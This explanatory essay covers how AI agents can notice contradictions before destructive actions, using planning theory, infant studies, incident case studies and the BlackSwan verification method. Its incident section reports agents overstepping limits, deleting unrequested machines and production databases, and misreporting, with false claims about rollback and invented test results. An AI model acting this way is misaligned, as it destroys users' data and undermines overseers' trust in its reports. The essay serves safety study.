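# Training AI agents to notice when observations contradict their expectations before they act destructively

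## What it means for an agent to notice a contradiction

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, runs it through a tool such as a command line, and uses the result to choose the next one. Companies use agents to write software, run servers and clean up data, and some of the agents' actions are hard to undo. Sometimes an agent is about to delete or overwrite something even though it has information that contradicts what it believes. Researchers in AI safety want agents to treat such a contradiction as a reason to stop and reconsider, and much of the theory they need predates language models.

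Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete an empty storage volume (a virtual disk rented from a cloud provider) that was left behind by a data migration. The agent finds a volume whose name looks right, but when it lists the contents before deleting, it finds files. It may have the wrong volume, the engineer may have forgotten that something was still on the right one, or the files may be leftovers that nobody wants. The agent can delete the volume anyway, investigate further, or ask the engineer. Agents have destroyed real data in similar circumstances.

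An agent's *world model* is whatever it uses to represent the state of its surroundings and predict what its actions will do. Part of it may be in plain text, such as a note that the volume is empty. The rest is in the neural network's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. An *expectation* is the observation that the world model predicts, either for the next step or for a check the agent has not yet made. An *expectation violation* is an observation that the world model made unlikely, whether or not the agent feels surprised. Here the agent expects an empty listing, and the files violate that expectation.

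Deleting the volume is a *write*, meaning any action that changes the environment. Listing the files only reads it, and an action that an agent takes purely to learn the state of things before a write is a *read-only check*. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in code, counting an action as a write if it calls at least one function that alters the environment's state, even if all its other calls are harmless. A *destructive action* is a write that removes or overwrites something and that nobody can easily reverse. Software makers use coarser categories. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, the supplier of a tool can label it read-only or destructive, and the protocol's reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, contrasts destructive updates with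 additive ones. These labels are hints and aren't guaranteed to be accurate. They also describe the tool rather than a particular use of it, so they don't show whether a delete command is about to run on an empty volume, where it is harmless, or on a full one, where it is ruinous.

### The four links

The listing can save the files only if four conditions hold. The agent must have an expectation about what is on the volume, obtain an observation that could contradict it, notice the mismatch, and then change what it does.

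The engineer called the volumes "empty," so it is easy to overlook that the agent may not expect them to be. If it has reduced its task to "remove volumes older than 90 days," it predicts nothing about their contents, and a long list of files does not contradict anything it believes. When the agent makes its prediction also matters. Oh and colleagues have the model state what a write should accomplish before it gathers new evidence, so that it cannot adjust the prediction to fit what it finds.

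A check can contradict an expectation only if its result depends on whether the expectation is true. An agent with a clear expectation that a storage volume is empty may still never check, or may confirm only that the volume exists and that its name matches the request. Both of those checks would give the same results if the volume were full.

Even if the agent lists the files, the listing may sit among thousands of lines of other output in a long run, and nothing the agent writes afterwards may reflect it. An agent's tendency to keep a belief after an observation has contradicted it is called *belief inertia*. An agent can also notice the contradiction and still fail to act on it. For example, it may write that the volume is unexpectedly full and issue the delete command in the same step.

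All of these failures have the same result, so an investigator who knows only that the volume is missing cannot tell which one occurred. Researchers disagree about which step is most likely to fail, and so they propose different remedies. Some think that agents seldom state an expectation or look for evidence against it. They propose *self-verification*, in which the agent checks a proposed action or a result before continuing. Others think the problem is how agents respond once they are surprised, and would deliberately add surprises to their training *rollouts* (a rollout is one complete run of an agent on a task).

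An *outcome reward* depends only on how a rollout ended, so an agent that deletes data without checking and happens to be right gets the same reward as one that checked first. *Process supervision* attaches training signals to individual steps, so it could reward checking. Another approach is to improve agents' world models, or their access to the ones they already have. If the mismatch is present in a model's activations but doesn't affect its actions, a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a fact from activations, might recover it. Some engineers would rather not depend on any of the four links, and would protect the data with safeguards that work however the agent behaves.

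### Surprise and belief

Write h for the agent's history so far (its instructions, its past actions and what it observed after each one) and a for the action it takes now. The world model then amounts to a probability distribution over the next observation o:

p(o | h, a)

The *surprisal* of an observation is −log p(o | h, a). With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, so an observation with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/1000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Surprisal is the simplest *surprise score*, a measure of how far an observation departs from the prediction. Researchers who train world models often use other scores.

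From surprisal the agent learns how badly it predicted. To know what to believe instead, it needs at least one rival account of its situation. Take the rival to be "this is the wrong volume", and give it a prior probability of 2%. Most other volumes on the account are in use, so if the agent has the wrong one, its chance of finding files is 90%. If it has the right one, the chance is 1%. Bayes' rule gives

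P(wrong | files) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.0278 ≈ 0.65

One listing has raised the agent's probability of a wrong volume from 2% to about 65%. The denominator, 0.0278, is the probability that the agent gave to finding any files, so the surprisal is about 5.2 bits. An empty listing would have had a surprisal of 0.04 bits and lowered the probability of a wrong volume to 0.2%.

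An observation can have high surprisal without being evidence that the agent has the wrong volume. Suppose the listing command takes a minute instead of a second, which happens once in a thousand runs on any volume. The delay has a surprisal of 10 bits, nearly twice that of the files, but the agent should still put the probability that it has the wrong volume at 2%, because the delay is equally likely whether the volume is right or wrong. The agent's belief should change according to the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 90 to 1 for the files. An agent that halted on surprisal alone would halt for slow disks, and stopping an action that was correct is a *false alarm*.

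These numbers are made up, and the answer depends most on the 1%. Some Linux file systems put a directory called lost+found on every new volume, so a volume that people call empty may well list something. An agent that treats every non-blank listing as "some files" might reasonably put the chance of seeing that on the right volume at 30%, which lowers the posterior to only 6%. An agent that reads the names and finds invoices, when it expected lost+found at most, gets a posterior at least as high as the earlier one. An agent can therefore calculate correctly and still miss the contradiction because it described what it saw too coarsely.

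### When a check is worth its cost

Whether 65% is a reason to stop depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the volume is the wrong one, L the loss from deleting the wrong one, and c the cost of a check that reveals the truth, such as a message to the engineer. An agent that deletes without checking has an expected loss of pL. An agent that checks first pays c, and then deletes only if the volume is the right one. So it should check when

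pL > c, or equivalently p > c / L

If a wrong deletion causes a loss of 20 and a check causes a loss of 1, the threshold for asking is 5%. The agent should go ahead at the prior of 2% but stop and ask at the posterior of 65%. If the loss from a wrong deletion is 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and the agent should ask before it has seen anything odd. The table gives the expected loss from deleting without asking, for comparison with the loss of 1 from checking.

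| What the agent has seen | P(wrong volume) | Loss of 20 | Loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listing yet | 2% | 0.4: delete | 20: check |
| A listing with files | 65% | 13: check | 647: check |
| An empty listing | 0.2% | 0.04: delete | 2.1: check |

At the higher stakes, even a reassuring listing is not enough for the agent to delete without asking. On these figures, finding files changes the right decision only when a wrong deletion would be between about 1.5 and 50 times as bad as stopping to ask. Below that range asking is not worth the trouble even if the agent finds files, and above it the agent should ask whatever the listing shows. I think this seriously limits relying on surprise, because an agent should check before a deletion that could do great harm even when nothing looks odd.

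The listing is an imperfect check, since a wrong volume shows no files one time in ten. At a loss of 20, an agent that lists first and asks only if it finds files cuts its expected loss from 0.4 to about 0.07. The listing is worth running if it adds less than about a third of the loss that a message to the engineer adds, and in practice it adds almost none.

The rule omits the option of dropping the deletion without asking anyone, which makes sense when p is close to 1 or the volume costs little to keep. It also assumes that the agent knows L, but the agent usually has only a rough idea of L, because the value of a file depends on whether somebody has another copy.

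### Robots, naval convoys and infants

The problem arose as soon as researchers had a machine carry out its own plans. *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, from the Stanford Research Institute, explained that a robot must monitor whether its plan is working because its software cannot fully model its surroundings. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), from the same institute, described a robot that pushed boxes between rooms under the control of two programs. One of them, the planner STRIPS, kept its world model as a set of logical statements, such as that box 1 is in room 2. Each action had a precondition and two lists of statements, one to delete from the model and one to add. Applying these lists gave the expected state after each step.

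PLANEX, the supervisor, compared those expectations with the robot's current model as the plan ran. Each remaining stretch of the plan had a set of conditions that must hold for it to succeed. PLANEX searched backwards from the goal for the shortest stretch whose conditions were met, then ran the first action in it. The robot therefore skipped steps that had become unnecessary by luck and repeated steps that had failed. If no stretch had its conditions met, PLANEX called STRIPS for a new plan.

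PLANEX tested only the statements that the plan relied on. If its designers had given it a delete action whose only precondition was that the volume exists, it would have deleted a full volume. It could also substitute one object for another. In a hypothetical example from Fikes and colleagues, the robot finds a different box already under the window it wants to reach and continues its plan with that box. That substitution is sensible, but an agent that substituted one storage volume for another could delete the wrong data.

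A PLANEX robot could change its plan but not its goal. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) presented a framework for agents that also reason about their goals. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) describes its cycle, in which the agent detects a discrepancy between expectation and observation, explains it, formulates new goals and selects one. For example, if a naval convoy's escort meets an unknown vessel, the agent may turn the convoy back to port, or hold it and send a ship to investigate. The later steps run only if the agent detects a discrepancy, so they depend heavily on what it checks.

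An agent could check only the preconditions and effects of its next action, which takes little sensing but would miss that a fire it put out earlier has restarted. It could also check everything it believes, but that takes far more sensing, most of it unnecessary. Dannenhauer and colleagues also consider intermediate policies, such as checking the accumulated effects of the agent's past actions every two, five, ten or twenty steps. They separate sensing actions from actions that change the world, and give each sensing action a cost. Reaching the goal at the lowest sensing cost is PSPACE-hard, which means roughly that no efficient general method is likely to exist. Their formulation doesn't account for damage, and it treats a discrepancy as either present or absent, without the probabilities used in the storage example. *R-HTN* (2026) distinguishes agents that detect a problem once they are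 in it, such as a vehicle already inside a forbidden zone, from agents that find the problem by projecting their plan forward, which is the only one of the two approaches that helps with a deletion.

Developmental psychologists have used expectation violations to find out what babies believe. In 1985, Baillargeon and colleagues showed 5.5-month-olds a screen that swung through 180 degrees like a drawbridge until the infants lost interest, then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen swung through its full arc, as though the box had vanished, than when it stopped at the box (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024, *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*). The difference disappeared when the box was out of the screen's path.

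Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of this kind with 1,899 infants. On average, the infants looked about two seconds longer at the unexpected event, a standardised effect of 0.29. Evidence of publication bias was mixed. The infants' response to sights that were merely new was about as large but varied with different factors, which fits the distinction between an odd observation and one that bears on a belief. Paulus (2022) argues that the method rests on too many questionable assumptions and that the field should abandon it. It is also not settled whether longer looking shows only that infants detect a contradiction or also that they are driven to explain it. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, argue for a drive to explain.

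Infants' mistakes may be more useful than their successes for training agents. According to Margoni and colleagues, babies who know that objects keep their size can still miss that a tall object should not fit inside a short container, because they have not yet learned to track height in such events. An agent that registers only "some files" can likewise miss a contradiction because it has left out the relevant details. Babies also detect violations where there are none if they hold a wrong rule. At 7.5 months, they are surprised when a box stays balanced on a narrow support under its middle. Infants are also less likely to be surprised when they have an explanation. If they have first seen two tall rabbits, they are not puzzled when a tall rabbit seems to pass behind a screen without appearing in its window, since there could be one rabbit on each side. An agent that decides the files must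 be leftovers also explains away the contradiction, but it has no comparable evidence for its explanation.

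## What agents had seen before they destroyed data

An account of lost data can show which of the four links failed if it records what information the agent had beforehand. Eight reported incidents are detailed enough to examine what the agent believed, what evidence could have contradicted that belief, whether the agent had seen that evidence, and what it did next. In some, the agent had already seen the contradiction and continued anyway. More often, a single read-only check would have revealed it. In at least one, the obvious check would have shown nothing wrong.

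### When the agent had already seen the contradiction

The clearest case comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, which reproduces a summary by an automated monitor that checks the company's internal traffic for misbehaviour. A user at OpenAI authorised an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the published account. The agent looked for them in one namespace, a section of the system with its own set of names, and did not find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed active processes and force-removed worktrees, which are working copies of a code repository. It later acknowledged that it might have destroyed uncommitted work on machine 6, and it stopped after the user objected.

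The agent expected three names and found none of them. The machines might have been in another namespace, somebody might already have deleted them, or the user might have got the names wrong. Only wrong names would be a reason to consider other machines, and even then only the user could say which ones.

The agent may have seen a second warning. Git does not remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes unless the command includes a force option. It is unclear whether the agent first tried without that option and was blocked, or included it from the start. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to the model's assumption that it may do anything the user has not explicitly ruled out. That fits this case, since nobody had told the agent to leave machines 5, 6 and 7 alone.

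The best-known incident happened a year earlier, in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change anything, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran the database command "npm run db:push" and wiped out records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Scripts with that name usually change a database's structure to match the code, and they can delete tables in the process. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes Lemkin's screenshots, in which the agent said it "panicked" when it saw that the database appeared empty.

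If the explanation is right, the agent expected records, saw none, and treated the mismatch as a fault to repair. An empty result can have a harmless cause, such as a query to the wrong table, and the agent could have checked for one without writing to the database. The freeze was another reason to wait, but an agent can break a rule like that without being wrong about any fact.

The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted. When somebody asks a language model to explain its actions, it generates an answer from the conversation so far, including any accusation in the question. That conversation usually includes its earlier commands, so it may list them correctly, but it has no reliable record of why it ran them. This agent's other statements after the deletion were also unreliable. It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune reported that he then recovered the data.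 The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covers database changes.

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online-course community DataTalks.Club, noticed a contradiction that his agent did not stop for. The agent, Claude Code, was managing his cloud infrastructure through Terraform, a program that creates and removes infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls that the agent announced a plan to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. It was already carrying out the plan because he had turned off its permission prompts. He stopped it and found that the state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform was treating his existing infrastructure as though it had never been built.

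The agent also had reason to be surprised. It had earlier advised Grigorev to keep the new project separate from his existing setup, so it had information that a setup existed. Grigorev knew roughly how large the plan should be, but the agent may not have used that information to form an expectation about the plan's size.

### When a check would have revealed it

Grigorev lost the database later the same evening, as he describes under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. While the agent was deleting the duplicates from the aborted plan, he copied over an archive that contained the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then proposed to finish deleting the duplicates with "terraform destroy",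 which deletes everything listed in the state file, and Grigorev let it. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups that Grigorev was counting on. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

Terraform normally lists everything it is about to destroy and waits for someone to type "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, the command that destroyed the data ran with auto-approve, which skips the wait. Neither Grigorev nor Rootly records what the list contained, but if Terraform printed it as usual, the production database was on it. The agent also had an earlier clue, because it was the one that had replaced the state file. It still acted as though the file covered only the duplicates, which looks like belief inertia.

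In July 2025, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, overwrote a user's files and then ran a check that did not reveal the loss. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked it to move a folder's contents into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. The Windows move command renames a file if the destination does not exist. Each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before, as WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) explains from Gupta's own analysis. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, adds that the agent then listed the original folder, saw no files and declared that stage complete.

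The original folder would have looked the same whether the files had arrived safely or vanished. Checking the destination would have shown which had happened, and a check right after the first move could have prevented any loss, because that move had only renamed the first file. If the failed command returned an error message, the agent also had contradicting evidence in its context and missed it. Outsiders can examine this incident more closely than most, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to Gupta's bug report and to what is said to be the full session log.

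In August 2026 a developer reported that Claude Opus 5 had deleted their whole profile folder when asked for a backup on a Windows computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. The agent seems to have been working in a Unix-style shell, which writes the folder C:\Users\ as /c/Users/. It apparently expected the Windows form, so it took the other for a backup that it had put in the wrong place and deleted it. Like the slow disk in the storage example, the unfamiliar path was an odd observation with a harmless cause. Listing the folder's contents, the obvious check, might not have corrected the agent, because a backup contains the same files as the original. It needed to check the folder's creation date or test whether the two paths led to the same place. The story rests on one Reddit post, so what it says the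 agent expected is somebody's reconstruction.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026, much as in the hypothetical storage example. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. When Crane later asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume.

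That reply is also an explanation after the fact, but the belief it describes would account for the command. The credential mismatch had no bearing on that belief, because it showed a problem with the credentials, not what the volume held or who was using it. To learn that, the agent would have had to look up the volume, which it could have done without writing anything. Crane at first had to fall back on a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered the data.

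In September 2026, an agent repairing software for analysing stock-options data had to rebuild a testing environment. Some of the folders there were junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files, as SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes. The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that its history was unrecoverable. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code and reports that the deletion took 103 seconds.

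A directory listing in the Windows command prompt labels junctions as junctions, so the agent could have found out that one was there. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, the agent had written a cleanup script to delete the files. An agent that deletes files one command at a time gets a result after each and might notice that something is wrong. If it uses a script, it may see nothing until the script has finished, so it has to check before it starts or write the check into the script.

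In the GPT-5.6, Replit, PocketOS and home-directory incidents, the agent met something unexpected and then deleted data to fix the problem or get around it. Abdelwahab remarks that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. An agent that got better at spotting anomalies but still treated each one as a fault to repair might well delete more.

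### When there was nothing to see

A user asked Cursor's agent to move a project folder to another drive. After the move succeeded, the agent tried to delete the original folder, which was now empty. Its command had one set of quotation marks inside another, and Windows misread it as an order to delete the whole C: drive. The user lost about 200 gigabytes, according to the forum post *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. Someone replying in another thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, called the scenario familiar and explained that a path can be reduced to the root of the drive when a command passes between two Windows shells.

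The agent was right about the folder, as a listing would have confirmed, but wrong about what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar report, in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because a command line reads a bare tilde as that directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another loss to a collision between variables.

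The Cursor agent could still have prevented the loss without suspecting anything. The Windows command rmdir removes a folder only if it is empty, unless the user adds an option that deletes the contents as well. The agent added that option, plus one that turns off the request for confirmation. Plain rmdir would have removed the empty folder but failed on a full drive. An agent can therefore guard against mistakes by choosing a command that fails if its expectation is wrong. Similarly, Git does not remove a worktree with unsaved changes unless the removal is forced.

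### Why the remedies differ

Some incidents fit more than one row of the table below, and DataTalks.Club appears twice because its agent made two mistakes. Prevention depends on what the agent still lacked when it acted.

| Situation | Incidents | What could have helped | What would have done little |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had seen the contradiction | GPT-5.6 virtual machines; Replit; DataTalks.Club (the plan to create resources) | Training the agent to stop, investigate or ask | Making it run more checks |
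| A check would have revealed it | Gemini CLI; home directory; PocketOS; Windows junctions; DataTalks.Club (the destroy command) | Making the agent state and test what it assumes | Training it only on contradictions that appear unprompted |
| There was nothing to see | Cursor's misquoted command | Safer commands, and protection outside the agent | Closer attention to the folder |

The GPT-5.6 agent had already looked for the machines and learned that they were missing, so another search would have produced the same result. It needed either training to respond differently to that result or a barrier that required the user's approval for any machine the user had not named.

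The PocketOS agent might have responded well if it had been told that its volume held production data, but nobody told it. Training it on rollouts where it comes across such facts without searching might not teach it to search for them. To find out for itself, it would have had to recognise that the deletion depended on an untested assumption, then choose a check that could prove the assumption false, which Gemini CLI failed to do.

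In the Cursor user's case, even an agent that carefully checked before deleting might have listed the folder, found it empty as expected and wiped the drive. The agent's world model was right about the folder but wrong about how Windows would read the command, and a more accurate prediction of that could have prevented the wipe. An independent backup or a delay before deletions become permanent could have limited the damage, and would have done so in the other incidents too. Abdelwahab reports that after the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave its programming interface the same 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had.

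### What 290 user reports add

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026, as groundwork for a filesystem that lets users review and undo what an agent has done. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The reports involved 13 agent products, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

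The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 reports by hand to develop the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output. Their figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits but leave out reports where the relevant fact is unknown.

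Writes made up 44% of the harmful operations, deletions 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. "Writes" here means harmful changes to a file's contents, such as replacing source code with placeholder stubs or real data with generated data. Elsewhere in this discussion, the word also covers deletions. Deletions get most of the publicity, but an agent that checked its assumptions only before deleting would miss a large share of the harm. In 40% of the reports where the outcome was known, the user could not recover some or all of the data.

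In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% Zhong and colleagues judged that it lied about what had happened, for example by inventing test results. In one report, an agent erased a file and immediately declared that no problems had occurred. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that showed when they found out, so the damage was often plain to a person while the agent was still working as normal.

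The 68% figure describes what agents did after the harm, so it cannot show how many had seen a contradiction beforehand. It also includes exploits, in which an attacker typically hides instructions in a web page or project file and the agent follows them. An agent that has been fooled has little reason to remark on anything. The figure for accidental destruction alone could be higher or lower.

The study's researchers traced 76 reports to an agent pursuing the wrong goal, 50 to an agent going beyond the scope of its task and 27 to an agent using a tool incorrectly, with some reports counted under more than one cause. The misquoted command and the file named "~" are tool errors of this last kind, which look like a minority of failures, though not a negligible one. In another 28 reports, the agent had lost the user's instruction because the software had shortened a long conversation to make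 room. If the agent no longer has the instruction "keep this folder", deleting the folder contradicts nothing it can see, so better noticing would not help. Zhong and colleagues make the related point that a better model alone cannot solve this problem.

None of these numbers is a rate, because nobody knows how many deletions agents carried out safely over the same two years. A rising count could reflect wider use. The record also leaves out small losses that nobody noticed and almost all successful stops, since hardly anyone writes about an agent that found unexpected files, asked a question and then deleted the right folder. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) cites 698 cases of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified between October 2025 and March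 2026, and that count has the same limitations.

OpenAI is better able than most to estimate how often agents destroy data, because it monitors its own internal traffic whether or not anyone complains. It also replayed past coding sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated environment. OpenAI found that the model took seriously objectionable actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though it describes the absolute rates as low. These actions include deleting cloud data without approval, but also disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so the rates do not show how often agents made deletions they could have avoided by heeding what they saw.

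## The case for making agents state and test their expectations

When asked afterward, the agent that deleted PocketOS's production volume could name the check it had skipped. Oh and colleagues argue more broadly that agents have an underused capacity to catch and correct their own wrong actions, and that a fixed procedure can draw it out while they run, without retraining.

The BlackSwan procedure is named after Karl Popper's point that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan can disprove it. Most earlier methods look for evidence that a proposed action is right, but a wrong action can pass every such check. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, but neither check can reveal that one guest cancelled in a message the agent missed.

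### From a draft action to a verdict

BlackSwan lets read-only actions run as usual and holds back every write. The model then goes through three stages, which Oh and colleagues call expect, suspect and test.

In the first stage, the model states in at most 500 characters what the write should accomplish. The prediction covers only this action, because if it also covered later parts of the task, work the agent had not yet done would look like a failed prediction.

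Next, without looking at anything new, the model lists up to five ways the prediction could turn out false. Each suspicion must be something that a read could settle, and must point to a particular part of the code, such as the ID in a delete command. This pushes the model to trace where that ID came from. Oh and colleagues suggest five kinds of error to look for: the wrong object, an incomplete set of objects, a wrong value or operation, a hidden state that changes what the action does, and a mismatch with the words of the task. If the model lists no suspicions, the write runs immediately.

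In the last stage, the model settles each suspicion from earlier output or from new read-only checks, of which it may run up to 50 per write. Oh and colleagues tell it not to count plausibility as evidence, and neither to defend the action nor to assume that the suspicion is right. For each suspicion s in the list S, the model returns a verdict v(s). The verdict is *true* if observations confirm the suspicion, *false* if they dismiss it, and *deferred* if no available observation can settle it. The rule is then:

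- if v(s) = true for at least one s in S, withhold the write and draft another action;
- otherwise, execute the write.

One confirmed suspicion is enough to stop the write, no matter how many others the model has dismissed. If the replacement action is also a write, it goes through the same stages.

The model has to write down its suspicions before testing them because a model that raises doubts while it is investigating tends to choose ones it expects to resolve easily. Its findings can also influence what it claims to have suspected. Oh and colleagues compare the written list to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to their hypotheses before collecting data. The model must also give a verdict on every item, so it cannot drop an inconvenient one without saying so.

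The agent about to delete the storage volume might predict that the empty volume left behind by the migration will no longer exist. Before looking, it might suspect that this is a different volume, that the volume holds files, or that a running server still uses it. It then lists the contents and finds invoices, which confirms the second suspicion, so the deletion does not run. If the agent had left "empty" out of its prediction, it could still notice the engineer's condition that the volume be empty when it followed the instruction to compare the action with the words of the task.

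The agent then drafts a new action with the invoices in view, but BlackSwan has no step that hands the decision to a person. The agent could message the engineer if it has a tool for that, or it could pick another volume, much as the GPT-5.6 agent picked other virtual machines. The new choice would at least face the same test. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot resolve a truly ambiguous instruction, and suggest that a future version could refer recurring suspicions to the user.

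Two of the defaults would be dangerous for deletions. The first is that a deferred suspicion does not block the write. If the remaining doubt is whether the engineer still wants the invoices, the model defers it because no read can settle it. The second is that the agent may redraft a blocked action at most three times in one step, after which the last draft runs even if the model has confirmed a suspicion against it. This limit keeps a benchmark run from stalling. An unsettled doubt about a full volume would usually be worth asking about, so for destructive actions the agent should stop and ask when a verdict is deferred.

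### What BlackSwan gains and what it costs

Oh and colleagues ran their main tests on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, such as email and shopping, with 457 functions that an agent can call. Each task has eight automatic tests on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete the task. The 417 tasks in the harder "challenge" split require apps absent from the training tasks. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, with its "thinking" mode (long reasoning before each answer) either on or off.

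They compared BlackSwan with three alternatives. ReAct, the standard agent loop, alternates between reasoning and acting, with no verification. ACE gives the agent a playbook of lessons from training tasks. ACCORD (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checks each write by looking for evidence that supports it. The table shows the share of challenge tasks completed. The agents that Oh and colleagues ran had one worked example in their instructions.

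| Method | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACE | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD, rebuilt by Oh and colleagues | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| ACCORD, as its developers reported | 69.8% | not reported |
| BlackSwan | 84.7% | 81.5% |

BlackSwan beat the best alternative by 14.9 points with thinking on and 25.2 points with it off. The second margin is somewhat inflated. ACCORD had no released code, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, and their version did much better when given three worked examples, reaching 71.9% with thinking and 69.3% without. Compared with those scores, BlackSwan's lead is 12 or 13 points in both settings. That is still large, and BlackSwan without thinking beat every alternative with thinking, so extra reasoning alone does not explain the gain.

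It also helped three other models on the same tasks. Completion rose from 12.2% to 27.6% with the small Qwen3-4B, from 53.0% to 73.9% with MiniMax M2.7, and from 77.5% to 83.5% with GLM-5.3-Flash. The strongest of the three gained the least, so the benefit could be smaller still for the leading closed models of late 2026, which Oh and colleagues did not test. On WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, success rose from 38.1% to 50.8%. Some of that gain may come from facts about the shop that the researchers added to the suspect and test stages, such as that every task has a matching product in the catalogue.

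In one experiment with thinking off, Oh and colleagues separated the two main ideas by varying whether the model looked for evidence for or against the write, and whether it wrote down what it would test before testing it.

| | Written down first | Formed while testing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the write | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Evidence for the write | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for evidence against the write barely helped unless the model first committed to a list. An instruction such as "consider how this could go wrong" may therefore do little by itself.

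All of these figures measure task success, not destruction avoided. An agent can fail an AppWorld task by forgetting to send a message, which destroys nothing. The closest measure of damage is the number of collateral changes, which are changes the task did not call for. BlackSwan made 26% fewer of these than ACCORD. It also set 39% fewer wrong values, but its largest reduction in absolute terms was in omissions, which fell from 24.9 to 16.1 per 100 tasks. Much of its advantage therefore comes from leaving less of the task undone. The counts also do not separate changes a user could undo from permanent ones.

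The procedure is expensive. If the model has any suspicion, each held-back write takes at least three extra model calls, one per stage, plus one for each further check. On Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-4B and MiniMax M2.7, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as ReAct at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It averaged fewer than one new read per verification, so most of the cost probably comes from the text the model generates rather than from the checks. It also rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, against 8.4% for ACCORD, and frequent interruptions could themselves do harm. A company could apply the procedure only to destructive actions, where the stakes most easily justify the cost, but Oh and colleagues did not test this.

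### Predicting a result and then reading it

Agents also fail after a check has returned the right answer. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated home that sees a knife on a table and then writes that it still needs to find one. They trace such lapses to belief inertia and devise a way to measure it.

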